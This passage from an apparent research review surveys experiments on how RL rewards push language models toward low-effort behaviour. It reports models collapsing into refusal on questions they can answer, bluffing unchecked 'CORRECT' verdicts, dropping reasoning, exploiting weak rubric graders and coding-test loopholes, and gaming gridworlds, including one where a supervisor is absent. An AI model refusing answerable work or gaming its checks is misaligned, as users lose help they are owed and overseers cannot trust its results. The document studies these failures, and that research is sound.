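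They tested the consequence on a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Each prompt stated a target accuracy, and the penalty for a wrong answer rose with the target. With normalization, the model abstained at almost the same rate at every target. Their method drops the normalization and gradually scales down the rewards during training. With this method, abstention rose from about 19% at a target of 10% to about 49% at a target of 90%.

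Removing the normalization was not enough. When He and colleagues scaled the rewards down fully from the beginning, the model again failed to distinguish the targets. Developers therefore have to preserve the difference between penalties and keep it large enough for the model to learn from.

*Honesty over Accuracy* argued that a single model has too little capacity to follow every penalty. This result weakens that argument, because He and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model to follow every penalty. They attribute an earlier failure to the training method.

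At λ = 1, normalization does not change the threshold, because break-even accuracy is already 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) also calculates. Che and colleagues give this as one reason some researchers have used a penalty of 1 with normalized rewards and avoided runaway refusal. Another is that, on those researchers' training data, answering every question may not have earned less reward than refusing.

### Tests on language models

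Che and colleagues tested the collapse by fine-tuning all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with three random seeds. The training data was 80% hard trivia questions, which the model initially got right 15 to 35% of the time, and 20% easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. They restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing, and a refusal ended the response. They compared each reward with the average reward of the other outputs in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalization could not have caused the result.

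On average, the mixture of questions strongly favoured refusal. With typical success rates of 25% on hard questions and 95% on easy ones, answering a hard question loses about 3.1 points on average and answering an easy one earns about 0.7. Over the whole mixture, answering everything averages about −2.4 points, while answering only the easy questions averages about +0.15.

On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Lost ability cannot explain why the models stopped answering, because their forced answers to these questions stayed 94 to 97% correct. In every run, the success rate stayed above break-even, with 95% confidence, for at least 432 of the 500 questions.

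A control run kept the same questions and KL anchor but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three seeds. The rewards on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to refuse the easy ones, as the shared-readout explanation predicts.

The reward and anchor gradients also vanished together. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero and the anchor's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient had a magnitude of 108 at the same step.

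Grading errors were too small to change this conclusion. A manual check of 3,600 answers found that the automatic grader mostly erred by rejecting correct ones. Correcting for this raised accuracy on the hard questions from 23% to between 30 and 35%, still far below the break-even accuracy of 82%.

The researchers also ran Qwen2.5-7B with one seed. This model was more cautious from the start. When given the option to refuse, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering the easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. In the control, the same median rose from 0.555 to 0.930 within ten steps and then to 1.000.

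The 7-billion-parameter model escaped between steps 6,310 and 7,943. Its median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65 because the model still refused many of them. The smaller model did not escape within 8,000 steps. This difference is weak evidence for an effect of model size, since there was only one run of the larger model and each model had its own set of questions. In the theory, small differences in how well the readout separates questions can also change the escape time enormously.

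### How far the result extends

Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the researchers built the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. The experiments therefore show that collapse can happen on questions a model can answer, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The theorem for whole responses assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters. Ordinary language models share parameters between the two, so the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

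The forced choice at the first token is another limitation, because a model normally writes a refusal in its own words, often after some reasoning. Che and colleagues did not test refusals of this kind, but other researchers have, with mixed results.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026) trained language models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value for saying "I don't know". Standard training could end with a model that always abstained. They separately proved that when a policy gives almost all of its probability to one outcome, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes.

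The same pattern appeared in a maze program with 4 million parameters, which could try to reach a goal or retreat to an easily reached safe square. When retreating earned a reward of 0.4, the program soon retreated every time, as it did at every other tested value from 0.3 upwards. At 0.2 it kept some ability to reach the goal but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it almost stopped retreating. Entropy bonuses did not help, as the analysis of the vanishing factor predicts.

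Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a penalty of 1 and free-form abstention. They report that during training, models often began abstaining on every question, after which learning stopped. In the final evaluation on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the collapse was incomplete. The Llama model abstained on 53.6% of questions and the Qwen model on 83.0%. The Qwen model's share of correct answers fell from 23.0% before training to 11.9%.

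Gao and colleagues attribute the drift to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which were common early in training and always favoured refusal. This explains why a model learns to refuse questions it gets wrong, but does not by itself explain why it also refuses questions it can answer. The control experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests a cause for those refusals.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found that changing the reward for abstaining hardly changed how often models abstained. They used GRPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.5, 0 or +0.5 for abstaining. With these rewards, answering breaks even with abstaining at 25%, 50% and 75% accuracy, respectively. Yet the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage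 points across the three rewards in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. That share ranged from about 19% to 92% overall, so every model still answered some questions.

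## Experiments that vary the reward

When training runs start from the same model, use the same questions and differ only in the reward, differences in their results come from the reward. The experiments below follow this design or come close to it. In most of them, changing the reward made low-effort behaviour appear or disappear. Few compare models of different sizes, so they provide little evidence about how a larger model would respond to the same reward.

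### A certain reward against an uncertain one

Bottman and Oblomkov studied training setups in which an easy verdict is rewarded without being checked. In their programming task, a model reads a Python function and answers either CORRECT, with no justification, or BUGGY, with an input on which the function fails. CORRECT always receives a reward of b. BUGGY receives r if a checking program confirms that the input exposes a bug, and 0 otherwise. On a buggy function, CORRECT is a false answer with a guaranteed reward, which they call a bluff. They call looking for a failing input an attempt.

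If attempts succeed with probability p, each one earns pr on average. Suppose GRPO samples n answers about a buggy function, k of them bluffs and the rest attempts. The group's expected mean reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the average reward of each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

Both change sign at pr = b. Any group that contains both kinds of answer therefore favours bluffing when pr/b is below 1 and attempting when it is above 1. The mix of answers changes only the strength of this effect.

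These formulas leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as did the training runs. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that including it would lower the threshold for one of their models from 1 to about 0.77, but did not train a model to test this.

The penalty rule is a special case. Adding λ to each of its rewards leaves every advantage unchanged and gives 1 + λ for a correct answer, λ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. With r = 1 + λ and b = λ, the condition pr/b = 1 becomes p = λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold.

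### The pull from questions where the easy verdict is right

The training set also contains correct functions, for which CORRECT is the right answer. Training on them makes the model more likely to answer CORRECT about buggy functions too. A training step therefore makes the model more honest about buggy functions only if

pr/b > 1 + κ

where κ measures this extra pull:

κ = s × (W₀ × c)/(W₁ × b)

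Let h be the probability that the model calls a given function buggy. The product h(1 − h) is largest when the model is undecided and zero when it always gives the same verdict. W₀ is the sum of this product over the correct functions, and W₁ is the sum over the buggy ones. On a correct function, the right verdict earns c more reward than the wrong one. The quantity s compares how updates on a correct function and on a different buggy function affect the model's verdict about a given buggy function. In this condition, p is an average that gives more weight to functions on which the model is undecided.

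For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, s was 0.89 and W₀/W₁ was 1.04. In the programming task c equals b, so κ was about 0.92, and an attempt initially had to earn nearly twice as much as a bluff. As the model learns to answer CORRECT reliably about correct functions, W₀ shrinks, and so does κ. A run that starts with pr/b between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore move towards bluffing at first and recover later.

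The coding model did this at pr/b = 1.25. It identified 66% of buggy functions before training, none by step 30, and 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 40 would have thought the drop was permanent.

Training on buggy functions alone, which sets κ to zero, removed the fall. The model identified 92% of the buggy functions by step 10, but by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy, because nothing in training discouraged that.

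Raising r has a similar side effect. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements on two coding models that above a ratio of about 2.2, training would also push the models to report bugs in correct functions. At a ratio of 2, the models recognized 79% and 78% of correct functions after 100 steps, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognized only 45% and 52%.

### Measured thresholds

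Bottman and Oblomkov tested the predicted threshold, pr/b = 1, in seven conditions. Two used coding models, and one used abstention on school maths problems. In the other four, the model had to decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. The model earned b for claiming that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. To earn r for claiming that the goal does not follow, it had to correctly list everything that does.

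Proofs in the Datalog tasks were two or three levels deep. For each depth, the researchers trained one model directly and another after a preliminary phase that raised p by rewarding only verified answers. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest response to at most 20% of the relevant test questions, and as surviving if it did so for at least 60%. In the maths condition, the honest response was to answer the question.

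| Condition | p before training | Nearest ratio pr/b at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, after preliminary phase | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, after preliminary phase | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
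| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. Of the six conditions with both ends of the range measured, four have ranges that contain 1 and two have ranges just below it. The results support a threshold near 1 but don't locate it precisely, because many of the ranges are wide and most of their ends are each based on a single run.

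The three-level Datalog task most clearly separates the effect of success rate from that of capacity. With r set to 1.39 times b, the original model had a ratio of 0.92, and none of its three runs survived. The preliminary phase raised p from 0.66 to 0.77 without changing the number of parameters. The same reward then gave a ratio of 1.07, and all three runs survived with 78 to 82% honest answers. The preliminary phase had also reduced κ, so the higher success rate may not account for the whole difference.

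Collapsed models still had the information they needed. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish the two kinds of Datalog question. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one question of each kind, the probe still ranked the pair correctly 92 to 99% of the time, although the models gave nearly every question the same verdict.

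### The race between improving and disappearing attempts

Below the threshold, training makes attempts rarer, but the remaining attempts still give the model practice and can raise p. The model recovers if p rises enough to bring pr/b above 1 before attempts disappear. If they disappear first, the model has no attempts left to learn from.

To test whether improvement causes the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control with random rewards. An honest verdict earned r with a fixed probability equal to the model's starting value of p, whether or not its evidence was valid. At the start, the average reward was the same as in the ordinary runs, but better attempts did not earn more.

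Nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold compared the checker with random rewards. Five of the runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

The results with the checker and with random rewards differed most on two-level Datalog at pr/b = 0.95. In each of four runs with the checker, honesty fell below 50% but recovered to between 68 and 85% by step 160. In the four random-reward runs, honesty ended at 1% or less. The success rate in the runs with the checker rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.06.

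A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only easier questions. The researchers checked for this by measuring how well the starting model did on the same questions. Attempts late in training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's attempts. Easier questions accounted for about 1 point of this difference and better answers for the other 11.

Chance decides some of these races. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs with the checker survived, although the two looked alike for the first 30 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov simulated the race using constants fitted to other runs and estimated the chance of survival at 15 to 59%, depending on how they modelled the updates. For three-level Datalog at 0.92, they predicted a 4 to 13% chance of survival, recorded before the runs finished, and none of the three runs survived.

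Payoff calculations that hold p fixed therefore predict too much collapse when the model is close to the threshold and can improve quickly. However, every run on two-level Datalog at a ratio of 0.80 still collapsed, because the model stopped making attempts before practice had helped enough. A schedule that starts with a generous reward and cuts it later is meant to keep the model making attempts long enough to improve.

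### An abstention threshold on school maths

For the abstention test, Bottman and Oblomkov used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model wrote its reasoning and ended with either a number or "I don't know". Its starting accuracy when it answered was 70.1%, which puts the predicted threshold at λ = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at penalties on both sides of that value:

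| Penalty relative to the predicted threshold | λ | Break-even accuracy | Test problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 0.59 | 37% | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 4 times | 9.38 | 90% | 1% or less (two runs) |

With the penalty at 1.25 times the threshold, the model should have stopped answering if its accuracy had stayed at 70%, but its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed the 75% break-even point within 40 steps. Skipping hard problems probably explains only part of this rise, because accuracy also rose to 79% at the lowest penalty, where the model answered almost every problem. The test did not include a random-reward control, so the evidence that improvement prevented the collapse is weaker here than for Datalog.

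At 4 times the threshold, accuracy reached 77% and 80% in the two runs, well short of the 90% needed. The model then abstained even on every test problem it had solved in all eight samples before training. Some of those problems may have been below break-even, since a model that solves a problem 85% of the time has a 27% chance of solving it eight times in a row. But the reward favoured answering the problems the model could solve reliably.

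Che and colleagues had produced a similar collapse by forcing a model to choose between answering and refusing at the first token. Here, the model could reason before it abstained, and it still stopped answering easy problems. The experiment locates the threshold only roughly, because it included no penalty between 1.25 and 4 times the predicted value.

### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

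A developer can also keep the penalty for wrong answers fixed and vary the reward for abstaining. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with "I Don't Know" added as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model with probability p of being correct earned 2p − 1 on average by answering. If abstaining earns r, the two choices have the same expected reward when p = (1 + r)/2.

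| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Granite 2B: share abstained | Qwen 4B: share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Without the fifth option, Granite started at 46.8% accuracy. Its abstention rate jumped when the break-even accuracy rose above that figure. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four break-even points, and its abstention rate rose more gradually. Even a model that is usually right will earn more by abstaining on some questions.

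Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to rewards for abstaining. But the two models also come from different families, and Qwen started with accuracy about 21 percentage points higher, so we would expect it to abstain less regardless of size. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Much of the abstention increased the reward. With an abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% and its correct answers from 67.5% to 48.0%, while its average reward under the same scoring rose from 0.35 to 0.50. With an abstention reward of 0, Granite still answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. With an abstention reward of 0.3, it abstained on every question and averaged 0.30. If it had answered as selectively as it did with a reward of 0, it would have averaged about 0.32, a difference too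 small to matter in a test of this size.

The effect of a reward can depend heavily on the model's behaviour before training. On a set of harder maths problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, even when the prompt allowed it. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained and answered 66% of the problems correctly. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, since the model produced too few abstentions for training to reinforce.

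They then used supervised training to teach Granite to abstain before reinforcement learning began, replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with the same abstention reward of −0.25, it abstained on 81% of the maths problems and answered only 8.6% correctly. Training had ended at a policy with an average reward of about −0.22, lower than the average of about −0.01 that the original model would have earned by answering everything.

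The supervised phase had probably also reduced the model's ability to solve the problems. When the penalty for abstaining was 0.95, almost as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, the model attempted 95% of the problems but solved only 25% of the full set.

On the medical questions, the same preparation had the opposite effect. With an abstention reward of 0, Granite abstained on 7% of questions after the preparation, compared with 78% without it. How much a model abstains therefore depends on its preparation as well as the reward.

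### A three-valued reward that worked

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the penalty rule with λ = 1, and its models did not collapse into refusal. They were trained with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and in one version were given retrieved documents. In that version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. It abstained on the remaining 24%.

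The model abstained mostly where abstaining was useful. On a subset of hard questions that almost no tested method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time. Wei and colleagues also found that abstention rose in training groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained at least one correct answer.

With a two-valued reward, which scored abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers, the model almost stopped abstaining. It answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% wrongly. With the three-valued reward, increasing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 raised the abstention rate from 15.4% to 24.0% and then to 33.7%.

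The reward may have worked because GRPO's normalization does not distort a penalty of 1, or because answering had a positive expected reward on the training data. Test scores from before training only partly support the second explanation. With retrieved documents, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.05 and 0.11 per question under the three-valued reward, so their answers gained more reward than they lost. Without documents, they scored −0.04 and −0.17, yet neither model collapsed. After training, Llama still answered 55% of the questions and got 70% of those right, while Qwen answered 34% and got 74% right. The training questions may have been easier than the test questions. If not, the models must have learned to tell which questions they could answer, which also prevents collapse in the theory.

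Low capacity did not cause a collapse here either. Two 3-billion-parameter models trained with documents abstained on 30% and 46% of the questions, compared with 24% for a 32-billion-parameter model. All three scored better than before training.

Wei and colleagues originally used a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. Replacing it with a simple rule-based checker, while keeping the same three rewards, caused Llama to abstain on about 96% of the questions and get almost none right.

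They attribute the difference to the language model's better judgment of partly correct answers. The break-even calculation suggests how this could work. Before training, about 53% of Llama's attempted answers were correct, slightly above the 50% it needed to break even. If a checker had rejected more than about 6% of those correct answers, answering would have earned less reward on average than not answering. A harsh checker can therefore have the same effect as a higher penalty.

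### Free choice of format

Low effort can also mean leaving out reasoning. *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared two format rewards on six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The strict reward required a block of reasoning followed by an answer block. The flexible one also accepted alternating blocks of reasoning and answers, or an answer block alone. Correct answers earned points under both.

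With the flexible reward, every run ended with the model writing only an answer block. The researchers found this with three training algorithms, on tasks in maths, programming and logic. Accuracy usually suffered. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with the strict format, and a negative number means that the flexible format did better:

| Model | School maths | Programming | Logical reading | Planning puzzles |
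|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Yi 6B | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6.9 | −0.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.7 | 1.4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 8.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The flexible format reduced accuracy in 21 of the 24 comparisons. Averaged over the four tasks, the smallest model lost about 2 points and the largest about 5. The larger models also took the shortcut, although they had more accuracy to lose, which is evidence against low capacity as its cause. Sanyal and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varied between repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

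The two conditions also differed in their prompts, not just their rewards. The strict prompt instructed the model to think before answering, while the flexible prompt allowed it to think if it did not feel comfortable answering. Some of the effect may therefore come from the prompt.

Sanyal and colleagues give three examples of outputs without a reasoning block, all from a model trained with the flexible reward. In two of them, the model still worked through the problem, but inside the answer block. In the third, it wrote only "10" for a problem whose answer was 13.

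Losing accuracy lowered the reward, because a correct answer earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 5, and both formats earned the same format points. If the two parts of the reward had equal weight, the 8.2-percentage-point accuracy gap for Gemma-3 12B on school maths amounted to about 0.66 reward points per problem. The policy that wrote out its reasoning would therefore have earned more under the flexible reward too, but training did not produce it.

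Sanyal and colleagues then tested whether models could learn a hard format at all. The easy format required only a boxed answer. The medium format also required answer tags around the boxed answer, and the hard format added a reasoning block before the tags. A response in the hard format also satisfied the other two, so it earned all three rewards.

Their paper's introduction states that the models never learned the hard format, but the results section describes them learning it last, after the easy and medium ones. When the hard format earned four times the reward of the easy one, the models again learned the easy format first, then improved on the other two together. The detailed results therefore show that the models learned the hard format late.

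Models failed to learn the hard format only in a separate test, in which each output could satisfy just one of the three formats and all three earned the same reward. Every run settled on the easy format. Once a model had learned it, switching could not increase its format reward. The test therefore shows which of several equally rewarded options training finds first, but not that a model would stay with an easy option if a harder one earned more reward.

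A stronger KL penalty kept one model from learning the shortcut. With β = 0.1, the model moved further from its starting policy, wrote shorter outputs and earned more reward than with β = 0.3, where it continued to write longer outputs.

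## Experiments that vary the size of the model

If low capacity causes low-effort behaviour, larger models should show less of it when trained on the same tasks with the same reward. This happens in some experiments, but in others size makes no difference or the larger models hack more. The result depends partly on how much skill the shortcut needs. Larger models also usually start with a higher success rate, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

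### A reward that favours refusal

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. Each had a supervised warm start before GRPO.

On a risky request, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. On a harmless one, answering earned 1.5 and refusing lost 1.5. If a request has a chance q of being risky, the expected rewards are therefore

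refusing: 3q − 1.5(1 − q)

answering: 1.5(1 − q) − 3q

Refusing earns a higher reward than answering when q, the probability that a request is risky, is above one third. In the training set, 234 of the 649 requests (36%) were risky, so a model that couldn't tell risky requests from safe ones would have earned slightly more by refusing everything (+0.12 per request) than by answering everything (−0.12). The reward also subtracted 0.01 per word. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 10, refusing earns more once q exceeds 23%.

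The researchers compared this reward with an answer-aware one, which cut each of these points by at least half and added up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference response. Suppose a response matches a quarter of the reference's words when the model correctly chooses whether to answer or refuse, and none when it chooses incorrectly. Refusing then earns a higher average reward than answering only when q is above 42%, so a model that couldn't tell the requests apart would do better to answer.

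A much larger model then judged the trained models' responses to 320 test requests. It counted unnecessary refusals and generic or irrelevant answers as hacking, but not correct refusals. It also compared each response with one from the same model before GRPO:

| Parameters | Hacking with the refusal-favouring reward | Hacking with the answer-aware reward | Responses worse than before GRPO, answer-aware reward |
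|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Hacking fell with model size under both rewards. With 320 test requests, each hacking rate has a standard error of about two to three percentage points, so the drop from 2 to 8 billion parameters under the refusal-favouring reward is much too large to be sampling noise. The difference between 8 and 32 billion is too small to interpret. Yao and colleagues do not report repeated runs. They also used 4-bit precision in the supervised stage for only the 2-billion-parameter model, which may have weakened its starting point for reinforcement learning.

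The largest model still got worse under the refusal-favouring reward. Its responses were worse than before GRPO in 54.9% of comparisons, and their average quality fell by 0.64 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.98 for the smallest model. The answer-aware reward helped at every size. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model hacked the reward about as rarely as the 32-billion-parameter model did without it.

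Larger models may have hacked less because they were better at recognizing harmless requests. A model that is confident a request is harmless earns more by answering than by refusing, even under the refusal-favouring reward. The researchers do not report how well each model distinguished harmless from harmful requests before GRPO, so the effect of this ability can't be separated from that of capacity.

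Recognizing the type of request did not help when the reward was wrong. On ambiguous requests, refusing earned 2 points and answering earned 0.5, so a model of any ability scored higher by refusing. Adding such requests to the training and test sets raised the hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% at 2 billion parameters and from 33.2% to 39.3% at 4 billion.

### An extreme reward with three training algorithms

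The researchers also tested a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, whatever the request. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, and all other responses lost 1 point. The highest-scoring policy was therefore to refuse every request with that phrase.

They trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO and two related algorithms. RLOO compares each output with the average of the others in its group, and DAPO changes how GRPO limits large updates. Across the three sizes, the hacking rate was 48 to 53% with GRPO and 67 to 68% with RLOO. Size had a large effect only with DAPO, where the rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion.

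Yao and colleagues attribute the DAPO result to representational capacity. They argue that small models cannot keep their outputs varied when the algorithm limits updates, while larger ones can. They do not test this, for example by measuring the variety of outputs or by changing capacity while keeping the starting policy fixed. The results with GRPO and RLOO show that a smaller model does not necessarily hack more under the same reward.

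A lower hacking rate here means that training moved the model less far towards the highest-reward policy. GRPO's apparent resistance may therefore reflect slower learning, and a longer run could have produced more hacking. The researchers observed that GRPO's reward rose more slowly than that of the other two algorithms at 2 billion parameters.

### Rubric grading from 7 to 32 billion parameters

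In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found no effect of model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. Each question had a rubric listing the points a good answer should cover, and GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak language model, decided which points a response had earned.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers used three stronger models to check the points that a model had newly earned. They counted a point as wrongly awarded if all three rejected it. At all three model sizes, about 39% of new points were wrongly awarded at the first check, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

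The larger models gave better answers according to the stronger judges, but the share of newly earned points that were wrongly awarded was similar for all three models. The models may still have collected different numbers of wrongly awarded points. The larger models' runs were also slightly shorter, at 450 and 400 steps compared with 475 for the smallest model.

Replacing the scorer had a much larger effect. When the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of wrongly awarded points stayed between 15 and 21% with no upward trend. Across the 7-billion-parameter runs, which also included science questions, 36% of the wrong awards went to responses that met only part of a requirement, such as covering one of two requested items.

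The experiment included no model below 7 billion parameters, so smaller models could behave differently. It shows that models well above that size exploit a weak scorer. Similarly, Sanyal and colleagues found that models with 4 to 12 billion parameters all stopped writing separate reasoning under a flexible format reward.

### Shortcuts in text gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to move around small grids drawn in text. The prompts listed the available moves but did not explain the goal or the reward. In some grids, they recorded a hidden score for the intended behaviour as well as the training reward.

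In a grid called Boat Race, the model is meant to complete laps, but it is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned a training reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, while completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50.

In another grid, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut lowers the training reward only when a supervisor is present. Models of all four sizes learned to exploit it. The hidden score was about 15 points below the training reward at 14 billion parameters and in two of the three runs at 7 billion.

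Island Navigation produced the clearest low-effort policy. The model loses a point for each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or enters water. A model that enters the water quickly therefore loses fewer points than one that wanders without finding the goal. The models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but the other runs did not reproduce this. That run is weak evidence for an effect of size, as is Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which stopped refusing late in training.

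These experiments come closer than most to varying model size while keeping starting performance fixed. On Island Navigation, all four untrained models averaged between −2 and −8 points, and on Boat Race their hidden scores were between −23 and −29. The models started out similarly poor and, despite their different sizes, mostly learned the same shortcuts.

Models with similar average scores can still differ in success rate in ways that matter for training. A model that reaches the goal in 2% of attempts has almost the same average score as one that never does. But with groups of four, as in these experiments, about 8% of the first model's groups would contain a success, compared with none of the second's. The successful 14-billion-parameter run may have begun with a few lucky attempts.

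A poor start did not always prevent learning. In Distributional Shift, a grid where the model has to avoid lava, all four untrained models scored between −52 and −60, but training improved performance at every size.

The researchers also tested much larger models without further training. On Boat Race, the version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters that was trained to reason at length completed laps and had a hidden score of 48, while the ordinary version of the same size scored −9. Telling the ordinary version to complete laps raised its score only to 22. Models of the same size can therefore differ greatly in ability depending on their training.

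### Exploits that need ability

Some shortcuts are too difficult for small models. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported that more capable reinforcement-learning agents often exploited faulty rewards more than less capable ones did. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found the same trend in Qwen2.5 language models, whose hacking rates after training were 8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. When questioned directly, the smallest model also showed little understanding of how to exploit the scorer.

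EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes how hard it was to make open models learn exploits. The research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Some loopholes needed only a particular string in a comment, while others required the program to change the inputs that the scorer used to calculate the expected answers.

During reinforcement learning, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the rewards from a weak scorer and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstated the amount of hacking, because the weak scorer sometimes accepted honest programs with bugs.

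EleutherAI then gave models supervised training on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed to find many of the exploits. It often passed problems where the only loophole was incomplete tests, but mainly because the tests left out the unusual inputs on which its honest attempts failed. A developer who counted every gap between the two scorers as a hack would have mistaken these programming errors for exploits.

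Among the more capable models, a smaller model hacked more often than a larger one that was about as good at finding exploits. After supervised training, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 billion both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen3 did so in fewer than 5%.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) concludes that larger and coding-specialized models are more vulnerable to hacking. However, it compares three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show much about the effect of size. The coding model hacked most, at 41%, despite having slightly fewer parameters than the general model that reached 17%.

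The opposite size effects make sense if size changes the success rates of both honest attempts and shortcuts. A model of any size can easily refuse or give an empty answer, so a larger model mainly gets better at the task, and honest attempts earn more reward relative to these shortcuts. A larger model is also more likely to succeed at an elaborate exploit, so hacking can increase with size, especially if the task remains difficult.

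### Size and the onset of hacking

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, 205 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 120 with a 4-billion-parameter one. It defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs were hacks.

In 305 runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own tests and passing them. The other 20 runs, ten at each size, rewarded programs that passed the examples printed in the prompt, even if they failed every other test. One such program stored the answers for three inputs and returned 0 for everything else. The prompt asked for "the most minimalist" code, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

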